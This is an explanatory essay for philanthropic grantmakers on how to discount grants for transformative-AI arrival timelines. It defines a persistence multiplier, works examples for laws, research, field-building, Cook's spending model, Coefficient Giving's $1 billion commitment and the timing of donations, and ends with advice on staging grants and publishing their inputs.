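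Laws have also lasted well. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 American state policies that voters had narrowly passed or rejected since 1900. According to a comment on Šimčikas's estimate, passing a policy raised its chance of being in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. This is good evidence about R(t), which covers everything except AI. It is weaker evidence about q, because none of those policies has had to survive transformative AI. A law may also survive without helping. Šimčikas worries more that a Polish ban on fur farming would push the farms abroad than that Poland would repeal it.

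Suppose a corporate pledge takes effect in year 4 and AI has a 90% chance of ending its benefit. A law takes effect in year 10, and AI has a 60% chance of ending its benefit. Without AI, each would make a difference for 30 years. If the median forecast is that AI arrives in ten years, M is 0.39 for the pledge and 0.53 for the law. If everything after AI's arrival is counted as zero, M is 0.32 for the pledge and 0.21 for the law. So the choice between them depends on whether the grantmaker has good reason to expect the law to work after AI arrives.

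Kankyoku (2026), in *Preparing the Animal Movement for AGI*, describes how American campaigners won cage-free pledges with deadlines almost a decade away, then used them to justify state laws. These laws bound companies that might never have kept their pledges. Kankyoku thinks this strategy is "not viable in 2026" because AI could transform the world at any time before 2040.

Whether that is right depends on the probability that AI arrives after 2040. If AI is certain to arrive by then, with equal probability in each year, a law that takes effect in year 10 and would last 30 years has an M of only 0.02. If the hazard is constant and the median arrival time is ten years, M is 0.21, and a law that covers every hen in a state could still be worth the money.

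Harmful laws can persist as well. Vaintrob and West note that US law requires the Department of Agriculture to buy surplus farm products, which keeps farms in business even when nobody wants the meat. They think a rule like this, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep factory farming going long after it stopped making economic sense. They consider preventing such rules the most promising work for the long run, though they found no specific project to recommend.

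The reasoning about laws applies only partly to ministries and courts, because a single grant can support several kinds of work. Suppose a donor pays for extra clerks to clear a backlog of cases and for a campaign to stop ministers from dismissing judges. AI could soon read case files faster than the clerks, so the benefit of hiring them has a high q and a short lag. AI doesn't give judges secure jobs, so the benefit of the campaign ends only if the government stops obeying its courts. That could happen, especially if automation makes rulers less dependent on their citizens, as Rethink Priorities fears.

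Similarly, AI may replace the statisticians whom a grant trained for a statistics office, but the office's legal duty to publish honest figures still matters.

### Research as acceleration

Most research brings forward a discovery that other people would probably have made later, so a project deserves credit only for the years in between. Evaluators sometimes treat advocacy this way too. Šimčikas reports that Animal Charity Evaluators modelled a Turkish cage-free campaign as bringing pledges forward by 20.5 years.

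Let d be the year when the project's result reaches users, and c the year when they would have had it anyway without transformative AI. If the discovery is equally useful every year,

M = ∫ S(t) dt / (c − d), with the integral running from d to c.

Suppose a project delivers a treatment in year 5 that patients would otherwise have got in year 25. AI has a ten-year median and is certain to make the same discovery. If patients get AI's version as soon as AI arrives, then

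M = (2^(−0.5) − 2^(−2.5)) / (0.0693 × 20) = 0.38

If AI's version takes another ten years to reach patients, it cannot arrive before year 10. The project's first five years of benefit then count in full, and the remaining 15 count as 9.3 years on average. M is therefore 14.3 / 20, or 0.72.

| Time for AI's version to reach users | M, 3-year median | M, 10-year median | M, 30-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
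| None | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 5 years | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| 10 years | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

M is higher with a three-year median and a ten-year lag than with a ten-year median and no lag, so a research funder should study how discoveries come into use as carefully as it studies AI forecasts.

The lag raises M only if the project gets through the slow steps before AI does. Suppose the grant pays only for the discovery, which scientists make in year 5, and testing and approval take ten more years whoever makes it. Patients benefit from year 15 instead of year 5, and without the grant or AI, they would have had the treatment in year 35. M falls back to 0.38 because the project's version and AI's both take ten years to reach patients. Using 0.72 for such a grant would count the delay for AI's version but not for the project's.

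The size of the acceleration matters less than it would without AI. With a ten-year median and no lag, a project that brings the treatment forward by 20 years, from year 25 to year 5, produces 7.7 expected years of benefit. One that brings it forward by five years, from year 10 to year 5, produces 3.0. The larger acceleration therefore produces about 2.6 times as much benefit, instead of four times.

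The date c also has to account for AI tools that fall short of transformative AI. If such tools would have moved the discovery from year 25 to year 15 anyway, the expected benefit is only 5.1 years.

How long AI's version would take to reach users depends on the field. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* describes the steps between an idea and its widespread use: making it practical, finding energy and materials, and fitting it into existing systems. According to the essay, cultivated meat, for example, would probably need years of factory building even after AI finds a cheap recipe. St Jules replied that a couple of years might be enough, because newly rich investors could pay for many factories at once. One of the essay's writers largely agreed, and said that laws and people's reluctance to switch were more serious obstacles.

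Some research also depends on facts that nobody has collected. The essay's example is how many farmed chickens have sore, inflamed feet. Sensors in barn floors might eventually measure this, but paying people to look may stay cheaper for some time.

### Building a research field

Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that supports scientific research on the welfare of wild animals, has published an analysis of what short timelines mean for its work. Its main strategy is to build an academic field, which it expects will take about 20 years to regularly produce findings that decision-makers take seriously. With a ten-year median, there is a 25% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived within those 20 years. If AI's arrival made the field worthless, M could not exceed 0.25.

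Wild Animal Initiative's strategy director estimated only a 5% chance that AI would shorten the work so much that building an academic field would prove a mistake. The charity thinks a field provides legitimacy and people to work on the problems. AI could replace some of the people, but the charity thinks 500 scientists with ten AI assistants each could still do much more than 50 scientists with ten each. Legitimacy may matter more once AI makes it possible to help wild animals on a large scale, because governments would still have to regard the animals' welfare as a reasonable thing to care about.

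That 5% is a judgement about the whole strategy, so it can't be used directly as q in the formula, but it does suggest that q is far below 100%. If q were 20%, for example, the ceiling on M would rise from 0.25 to 0.85.

In *What would make you know it's not working?*, Wild Animal Initiative has since named AI as the most plausible reason its strategy could fail, because AI could change research so much that academia becomes irrelevant. The charity hadn't found an alternative that seemed more robust and asked readers to suggest one.

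Short timelines have a clearer effect on which research comes first. Wild Animal Initiative expects AI to speed up theory and computer modelling before fieldwork, because software can't yet take a blood sample from a wild bird. The organisation calls questions that could wait for AI "puntable". If AI will soon model animal populations far better than people can, scientists should spend more of the time before then measuring how animals fare and testing whether those measurements are valid. The organisation's strategy director would very probably have prioritised modelling if there were no chance of transformative AI.

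Waiting for AI to answer a research question does more harm the longer AI takes to arrive. It is also a bad idea when other work depends on the answer. Nobody can study what improves a species' welfare without a valid way to measure it, so finding one may be worth doing now even if AI could do it faster later.

The charity's recommendations depend on when transformative AI arrives and what happens afterwards. If it is more than 20 years away, the charity would concentrate on building the field. If it comes sooner and makes the field irrelevant, the charity would choose projects that help animals before then or prepare people to use AI. In intermediate cases, it favours a mixture of these approaches. It would also spend more on public communication, because people may have to decide much sooner than it had expected whether to intervene in nature.

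### Investments that AI makes more valuable

AI can also make some investments more valuable, such as the payment system and the trained regulators described earlier. In research, these tend to be investments in the parts that AI can't speed up as easily, such as hospitals that are ready to test new drugs. Wild Animal Initiative makes a similar argument for collecting data, because even an AI that cares about wild animals would give bad advice if nobody had measured how those animals live.

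Conrad recommends that grantmakers ask which obstacle would matter most if science became much faster, then fund work on that obstacle. He thinks policy and regulatory work on alternative proteins becomes more attractive if AI is about to solve the technical problems of cultivated meat. Harris gives the example of a possible EU-wide ban on cultivated meat, which could last for decades and keep a finished product off the market.

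Suppose a donor builds a network of trial sites that opens in year 3 and would operate for 20 years. Without transformative AI, the network tests one treatment a year. For the first five years after AI arrives, it tests five a year. After that, AI companies have built something better and the network adds nothing. The median forecast is again that AI arrives in ten years.

Following the earlier rule, the gain goes on a separate line. The probability that AI has arrived within the past five years is F(t) − F(t − 5), so

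M = [∫ (1 − F(t)) dt + 5 × ∫ (F(t) − F(t − 5)) dt] / 20, with both integrals running from year 3 to year 23.

The first part, which treats AI purely as a nullifying event, comes to 0.44. The second adds 0.87, for a total of 1.31. A donor who used only the first part would reject a network that AI makes more valuable on balance.

The total depends heavily on whether AI companies would need these particular sites, which nobody has been able to test. If there is only a 30% chance that they would, and AI otherwise makes the network useless, M is 0.70. M reaches 1 at a chance of about 64%. One commenter on *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* was sceptical of such claims in general, and thought a project that looked good before anyone considered AI would rarely look much better afterwards. The essay's writers offered two counterexamples. Controls on the ingredients of biological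 weapons matter more once AI can supply the missing knowledge, and a ban on a cruel farming technology matters more if AI is about to make it profitable.

Vaintrob and West were doubtful about the second example because they expected regulations on automated farming to take years to pass, by which time AI might have changed farming again. The same problem affects the trial sites. If the network opened in year 10 instead of year 3, its M would fall from 1.31 to 0.83, because AI would be more likely to have arrived and advanced further before the first patient enrolled.

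Regulators could lose their importance even sooner. A reply to *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* argues that predictions about how regulators would treat cultivated meat become irrelevant if AI replaces them. A donor who trains officials to assess new foods should therefore estimate how long governments would keep using human officials after AI arrives, and count the extra benefit only for those years.

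## Using the result to choose and time grants

A grantmaker can't decide what to fund from the persistence multiplier, M, alone. A programme that keeps only 27% of its value can still be the best use of the money if its value before discounting was far enough above that of the alternatives.

### The break-even rule

Let V be the good a programme does per dollar before any allowance for AI. A slow programme beats a fast one if

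V(slow) / V(fast) > M(fast) / M(slow)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. The slow programme is still worth choosing after the adjustment only if it looked at least this many times as good as the alternative beforehand.

With a constant hazard and a ten-year median, a benefit spread over the first year keeps 0.97 of its value and the 20-year stream that starts in year 10 keeps 0.27, a ratio of about 3.6. If the slow programme would deliver 20 units of good without AI, its discounted value is about 5.4 units. A fast programme of the same cost would therefore need to deliver more than 5.6 units before discounting to beat it.

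| Median arrival time | M, one-year benefit | M, 20 years from year 10 | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.89 | 0.02 | 42 |
| 5 years | 0.93 | 0.08 | 11 |
| 10 years | 0.97 | 0.27 | 3.6 |
| 20 years | 0.98 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| 30 years | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| Equal credence in 3 and 30 years | 0.94 | 0.33 | 2.9 |

These break-even ratios all assume that AI ends the benefit as soon as it arrives. If the nullification probability, q, is 50% for both programmes, the ten-year ratio falls from 3.6 to 1.5. Stating q alongside a break-even ratio is about as important as stating the forecast.

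### Whether short timelines settle the matter

Some animal advocates have already moved towards programmes that pay off within a few years. One objection is that few people think there is less than a 10% chance that the world will still be recognisable in ten years, and that even at 10%, advocates should choose a long-term programme if it is more than five times as good as a short-term one.

The rule also allows a long-term programme to win, but a threshold of five times as good is too low. If the hazard is constant and leaves a 10% chance of no arrival after ten years, the fast programme keeps 89% of its value. A programme whose whole benefit comes in year 10 keeps 10%, so it has to be about nine times as good. A 20-year stream of benefits starting in year 10 has to be about 42 times as good, because the same hazard, which implies a median arrival time of three years, keeps reducing the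 value of later years. If the 10% is instead the chance that AI never arrives, those later years are safe and the stream only has to be nine times as good. Five times is enough only for a benefit that comes all at once about seven and a half years from now.

In a rougher version of the argument, AI raises the relative value of quick programmes by a factor of three or four, which is almost exactly what a median forecast of ten years implies.

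Long plans also face risks unrelated to AI. A 20-year plan to build a research field needs continued funding, political stability and governments that still listen to scientists, and a small yearly chance of losing any of these adds up. If such risks end the benefit at a rate of 5% a year, they alone require the delayed programme to look 2.6 times as good on paper as the fast one. Adding AI with a ten-year median arrival multiplies that by 3.2, for a total of 8.3. Accounting for AI therefore rules out a plan that looks five times as good, whereas one that looks only twice as good was already a poor choice.

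Some donors also dislike grants that will probably make no difference, even when the expected value is high. With a ten-year median, the delayed programme has a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Spreading the money over many slow programmes doesn't reduce this risk much, because AI's arrival could end them all at once, but adding some fast ones does. However, a donor who insists on a 90% chance of achieving something has to reject every programme whose benefits start more than about 18 months from now, and the donor's higher success rate doesn't help the people those programmes would have benefited.

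A grant can also have option value. If the study of wild animal welfare loses its funding and its scientists leave, nobody can rebuild it quickly in 2035, even if AI still hasn't arrived. That could justify a small grant to keep the field alive, even with a 10% chance that it will still matter. An evaluator who has already included the field's future findings in the benefit profile shouldn't add option value on top, because that would mostly count the same findings twice. The only extra value comes from being able to decide later with better information, which an evaluator can measure by comparing a plan that waits with one that commits now.

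### Cook's model of fast and slow spending

The break-even rule applies to a single dollar, but a foundation has to divide an endowment between fast and slow programmes, and between this year and later years, while each programme gets less cost-effective as it receives more money. In 2022, Tristan Cook built a small model of this problem for *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, where "neartermists" are people who work on or donate to global health or animal welfare. The model uses optimal control, meaning it searches over whole spending paths for the one that does the most good.

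It starts with the foundation's money, W. The money earns interest at a rate i and goes out as fast spending, x(F), and slow spending, x(S):

dW/dt = i × W − x(F) − x(S)

Fast spending does its good at once. Slow spending adds to a stock, B, of benefits that are still flowing, such as the pupils of a better school who are still earning more. The stock fades at a rate δ:

dB/dt = c(S) × x(S)^a(S) − δ × B

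The constant c(S) measures how effective slow spending is. An exponent a(S) below 1 gives diminishing returns. If a(S) is 0.5, for example, a foundation has to spend four times as much to do twice the good.

In each year, the foundation gets credit for its fast spending and for the whole stock, multiplied by the probability that AI has not arrived:

(1 − F(t)) × [(c(F) × x(F))^a(F) + B(t)]

Cook then adds a term for a warning. With probability p, the foundation learns a year ahead that AI is coming and spends everything it has left on fast programmes:

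p × F′(t) × W(t)^a(F)

Here F′(t) is the slope of the arrival curve. The model discounts both terms for other risks and adds them up over time.

The first of Cook's two published runs assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2061. It also assumes that the best fast programmes do five times as much good as the best slow ones in the first year, but only a quarter as much over the long term. Capital grows by 5% a year, the discount rate for other risks is 3%, and the chance of a warning is 50%. The foundation spends on both kinds of programme throughout, partly because of AI and partly because it has already funded the cheapest slow opportunities. The second run changes only the forecast, to 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, and the foundation spends more on fast programmes. Neither run's chart shows the spending that would follow a warning.

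A hand calculation gives a sense of the size of the shift. Cook's inputs imply that a slow benefit fades by about 5% a year. With a constant hazard h, a slow grant is then worth

4 × 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.03 + h)

times as much as a fast grant of the same size. That comes to 2.5 without AI, 1.7 with the first forecast and 1.2 with the second. If the good done rises with the square root of spending, the best split follows the square of this ratio, so slow programmes get 86% of each year's spending without AI, 74% with the first forecast and 59% with the second. Even at a median of just under six years, where the two kinds of grant are equally good, slow programmes would still get half. Diminishing returns turn the sharp cut-off of the break-even rule into a gradual shift.

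Diminishing returns also limit how much good funders can do by spending quickly after a warning. If good done is again the square root of annual spending in millions of dollars, $100 million spent in one final year does 10 units of good, whereas $10 million a year for ten years does 32. Cook suggests that funders consider building the capacity to spend quickly before they need it, which would reduce that loss.

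Cook built the model for illustration and calls it "not very robust" and sensitive to its inputs. It fits the forecast into a finite period, which creates an artificial jump in the probability of arrival. It treats other risks crudely and assumes that opportunities to do good never get better or worse. It also fixes the warning at exactly one year and assumes that every slow benefit ends when AI arrives, so it has no q and no transfer lag. A foundation can rely on the direction of the result, but not on the percentages.

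In a comment on *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending*, Jackson Wagner objected that it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who becomes sure AGI is imminent to put everything into quick welfare projects. Wagner thought such a funder should prepare for AGI instead. Cook partly agreed and expected the idea to seem more natural as AGI got closer. In a 2025 exchange under ScienceMon's essay, Cook called spending everything at the last minute a bit silly but still defended spending at a higher rate.

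### Spending sooner is a separate choice

A funder can respond to short timelines by paying for the same programmes earlier or for different programmes that work faster. The table shows the surviving value per dollar available today, assuming a median arrival time of ten years and no benefit from the money once AI has arrived.

| When the funder pays | Fast programme | Slow programme |
|---|---|---|
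| Now | 0.97 | 0.27 |
| In five years, no return on savings | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| In five years, 5% real return a year | 0.87 | 0.24 |

Waiting reduces the value of both programmes by the same proportion, so the break-even ratio is 3.6 in every row. With a constant hazard, the forecast is an equally strong reason to hurry whichever programme the funder prefers. Savings have to earn 7.2% a year after inflation to make up for the delay, or 26% a year if the median forecast is three years.

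In the largest recent case of spending sooner, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which it announced on 23 July 2026 in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). The increase nearly doubles its total commitments to GiveWell's recommendations over the previous decade. Coefficient Giving describes it as a one-off surge.

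Its main reason is that it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, from its largest backer, Good Ventures, and from others. That money will fund the cheapest ways to save lives, so a dollar does more now than it will later. Charities also need time to hire staff and expand into new regions before they can absorb larger sums.

AI timelines are "a secondary factor" in how fast Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures spend. Both generally expect that transformative AI, if it goes safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. The more likely or sooner that is, the stronger the reason to spend a fixed budget faster. The people making the decision don't share a single forecast. Another reason for faster spending is that Good Ventures has long preferred it.

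GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) doesn't mention AI timelines. GiveWell attributes its growth to a research team that has doubled to 79 people in two years, larger grants, gaps left by cuts in foreign aid, and a lower bar for funding. It has lowered the minimum cost-effectiveness for programmes it funds from eight times its benchmark to six, which it thinks could add about $90 million in grants this year.

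*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a commentary by someone who runs a global health fund, gives AI a larger role in the decision. It cites Coefficient Giving's remark that the expected money depends on "some extremely volatile assets", takes these to be stakes in AI companies, and concludes that AI wealth and short timelines now set the budgets for bed nets and vaccinations. Coefficient Giving doesn't name the assets, so this is an inference. If the inference is right, the main reason and the secondary one are linked, because the futures in which AI companies become enormously valuable are largely those in which AI arrives soon. The new money would then come when little time was left to use it.

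The expected money may never come. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the sum as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that goes to philanthropy soon, and the share of that for global health and wellbeing. The funder thinks the total is as likely to be far above its estimate as to be low or zero, and would rather act now and adjust later.

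The $1 billion doesn't show that Coefficient Giving applies a steep AI discount to slow work. It chose GiveWell mainly to bring the two organisations' funding bars closer together, and because GiveWell can move large sums with little extra administration. Neither reason favours faster programmes. Many of the grants do pay off quickly, such as $10.2 million to add iron to wheat flour in India, at about 17 cents per person a year. But that is partly because direct delivery of health programmes is easier to expand than advocacy or research. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* was still inviting research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change in transformative AI scenarios, for example in how much weight they give health relative to income.

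### The case for saving instead

The table assumed that money is useless after AI arrives. In Forethought's conversation *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson dispute this. They argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline, and that philanthropists should spend most of their money while AI is rapidly improving. By then, their investments could have grown 10 to 100 times, and AI workers could do the jobs that charities struggle to fill. MacAskill worries that waiting would fail if good philanthropy depends on lessons that take time to learn. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

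In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Carol N (2026) reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give 5% of their current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N thinks the share should be 30–50%, because many future donors already own shares in AI companies and total giving will grow faster than anyone's investments. A tenfold return is much less impressive if everyone else's money has also grown tenfold.

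For global health, the dispute is about whether poor people will still need the money. Caleb Maresca, replying to ScienceMon, feared that AI would leave billions of people without work or savings, in which case donors should hold capital for them. Cook thought it more likely that capital would be of no use after AGI. A grantmaker who has set q has already taken a position on this. If they gave deworming a high q because everybody will be rich, they can't also save in order to help the poor afterwards. Expecting farmers to stay poor is a reason to save, but also a reason to discount deworming much less. Saving looks best against slow programmes if wages disappear and people still need cash.

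A donor who can't settle these questions could follow Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*. If AI were certain to arrive in five years, the donor would give 20% of the starting sum each year, and if it were certain to arrive in ten, 10%. With equal credence in each, the donor runs both plans with half the money, giving 15% a year for five years and 5% a year after that. In general, the share to give in year T is

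x(T) = ∫ F′(t) / t dt, with the integral running from T onward.

With a seven-year median, Dickens gets about 20% in the early years and less later. The method leaves out investment returns and assumes that giving evenly would be right if the date were known. In the simple example, a quarter of the money is still unspent if AI arrives in year 5. Cook and Corlouer (2022) reached a similar range in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, with the larger project from which Cook's model grew. They concluded that AI safety funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% under some views. Safety funders are trying to influence AI itself, so these figures don't transfer directly to bed nets.

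### Grants for both kinds of future

Conrad, the alternative-protein grantmaker, thinks funders outside AI have prepared for the money AI may bring but not for the changes. He puts at least a 50% chance on transformative AI arriving within one to six years. Within their existing strategies, he wants grantmakers to at least fund more projects that would still be worthwhile if timelines are short. He also wants them to look outside those strategies for projects whose benefits would be perhaps 10 to 100 times their usual bar if transformative AI arrives soon.

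A funder needs to check both suggestions with the expected-value calculation. It is good for a grant to hold up in both futures, but a funder can give up too much expected value to get that. Suppose one grant is worth 3 units if AI comes late and 0.2 if it comes early, and a sturdier grant is worth 1.5 either way. The sturdier grant is better only if the chance of early arrival is above 54%. Conrad's own range for the next five years is 25–60%. At 25%, choosing the sturdier grant gives up 0.8 units, and at 60% it gains only 0.2.

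The projects with extreme payoffs look more promising. At a 25% chance of early arrival, a payoff of 10 to 100 times the bar is worth 2.5 to 25 times the bar in expectation. But if the funder has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right bottleneck, the range drops to 0.25 to 2.5 times the bar. Conrad gives no worked estimates for particular projects, so the argument is a reason to search for such projects but doesn't show that they exist.

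The commenter Dicentra found it strange to accept such short timelines without asking whether to leave the field and work on making AI go well. Conrad agreed and said he had been considering this himself, but he had written for people who don't plan to switch. He expects few to switch, because they know their own field and would probably be worse AI grantmakers than people with years of experience in AI non-profits. He also admitted that his position might be a form of denial. Another reply in the thread of *Non-AI grantmakers should be pricing in AGI timelines more* said that these grantmakers could do other useful work on AI, and that by staying in their field they might draw funders away from AI safety.

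The persistence multiplier (M) can't resolve this objection. The discussion of *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* separates the claim that AI undercuts other work, by making its results irrelevant, from the claim that work on AI outweighs it, by being more important. M measures only the first effect. An M of 0.92 for saving a child's life means that AI does little to undercut bed nets, but a grant for AI safety could still do more good. Comparing the two requires an estimate of how the AI safety grant changes when transformative AI arrives or how it turns out, which the method deliberately leaves out.

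The discount does affect how large the advantage of AI work has to be. If a slow programme keeps 30% of its value, AI work needs to be only 0.3 times as good as the programme looked before the discount. That essay warns against applying any such percentage to a whole field, since AI can raise the value of some projects. Personal circumstances also matter. ScienceMon, the biologist who had pledged to donate, had neither the technical skills nor the policy conviction for AI safety. Wagner replied that the "parody" remark, which had stung, was aimed at very large funders and that anyone giving to effective global health charities was doing something admirable.

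### Staging, review and publication

When forecasts are this unstable, a funder should avoid paying for ten years of work at once. Suppose the delayed programme looks five times as good as the fast alternative. The funder pays half the cost now and half in year 5, and the first half achieves nothing without the second. With a ten-year median, the programme exceeds the break-even ratio of 3.6.

If AI hasn't arrived by year 5, the first payment is already spent, so each remaining dollar buys ten times as much as it would in the fast programme. The benefits are also only five years away. If the median forecast is still ten years away, the new break-even ratio is 2.5, which is below ten, so the funder should make the second payment as planned. If the median has shortened to three years, the ratio is 13, which is above ten, so the second payment should go to the fast programme. A funder who had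 paid in full at the start would not have that choice.

Staging makes it harder for a research charity to hire people for long projects, because each grant is short. Coefficient Giving's recent calls for proposals show two ways of handling this. Grants in the call on transformative AI last up to two years by default, and grants to found an organisation are typically renewable. Coefficient Giving's Launchpad scheme for new funds offers $200,000 to $10 million over up to 24 months to develop a plan. A separate track offers $10 million to more than $50 million over up to 36 months to funds that are ready to operate. Neither scheme ties renewal to an AI forecast, but a grant agreement could do so and set aside money for an orderly closure.

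Each grant also needs a date for the next calculation and a list of events that would prompt an earlier one. Sarma and colleagues recommend triggers that anyone can observe, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or doing more than half of AI research. They warn that yearly reviews will be too slow if transformative abilities emerge in the late 2020s. Dickens advises recalculating before every donation.

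The most useful trigger for an early review is the median forecast crossing the point at which the funding decision would change. For the programme with a fivefold advantage, that point is about 7.8 years until transformative AI, so a move from nine years to seven calls for an early review, while a move from 30 to 15 can wait for the scheduled one. To avoid stopping and restarting a charity's funding whenever one forecaster revises an estimate, the funder can require the change to appear in forecasts from at least two independent groups.

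Some triggers should be unrelated to general AI forecasts. An Against Malaria Foundation employee, commenting on *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?*, said that AGI timelines made no difference to his daily work, but that the charity closely follows vaccines, gene drives and new insecticides. Any of these could make bed nets less necessary long before AI transforms the economy.

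Finally, the funder should publish the inputs beside the result, so that a reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it. For the example above, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and forecast date | Transformative AI, forecast of December 2026 |
| Arrival curve | Constant hazard, ten-year median |
| Nullification probability, q | 100% |
| Transfer lag, L | None |
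| M, slow programme and fast alternative | 0.27 and 0.97 |
| Advantage before AI, and break-even ratio | 5 times, against 3.6 |
| Decision changes if | Median falls below 7.8 years |
| Next calculation | June 2027, or sooner if a trigger occurs |
| Second payment | Year 5, after a new calculation |
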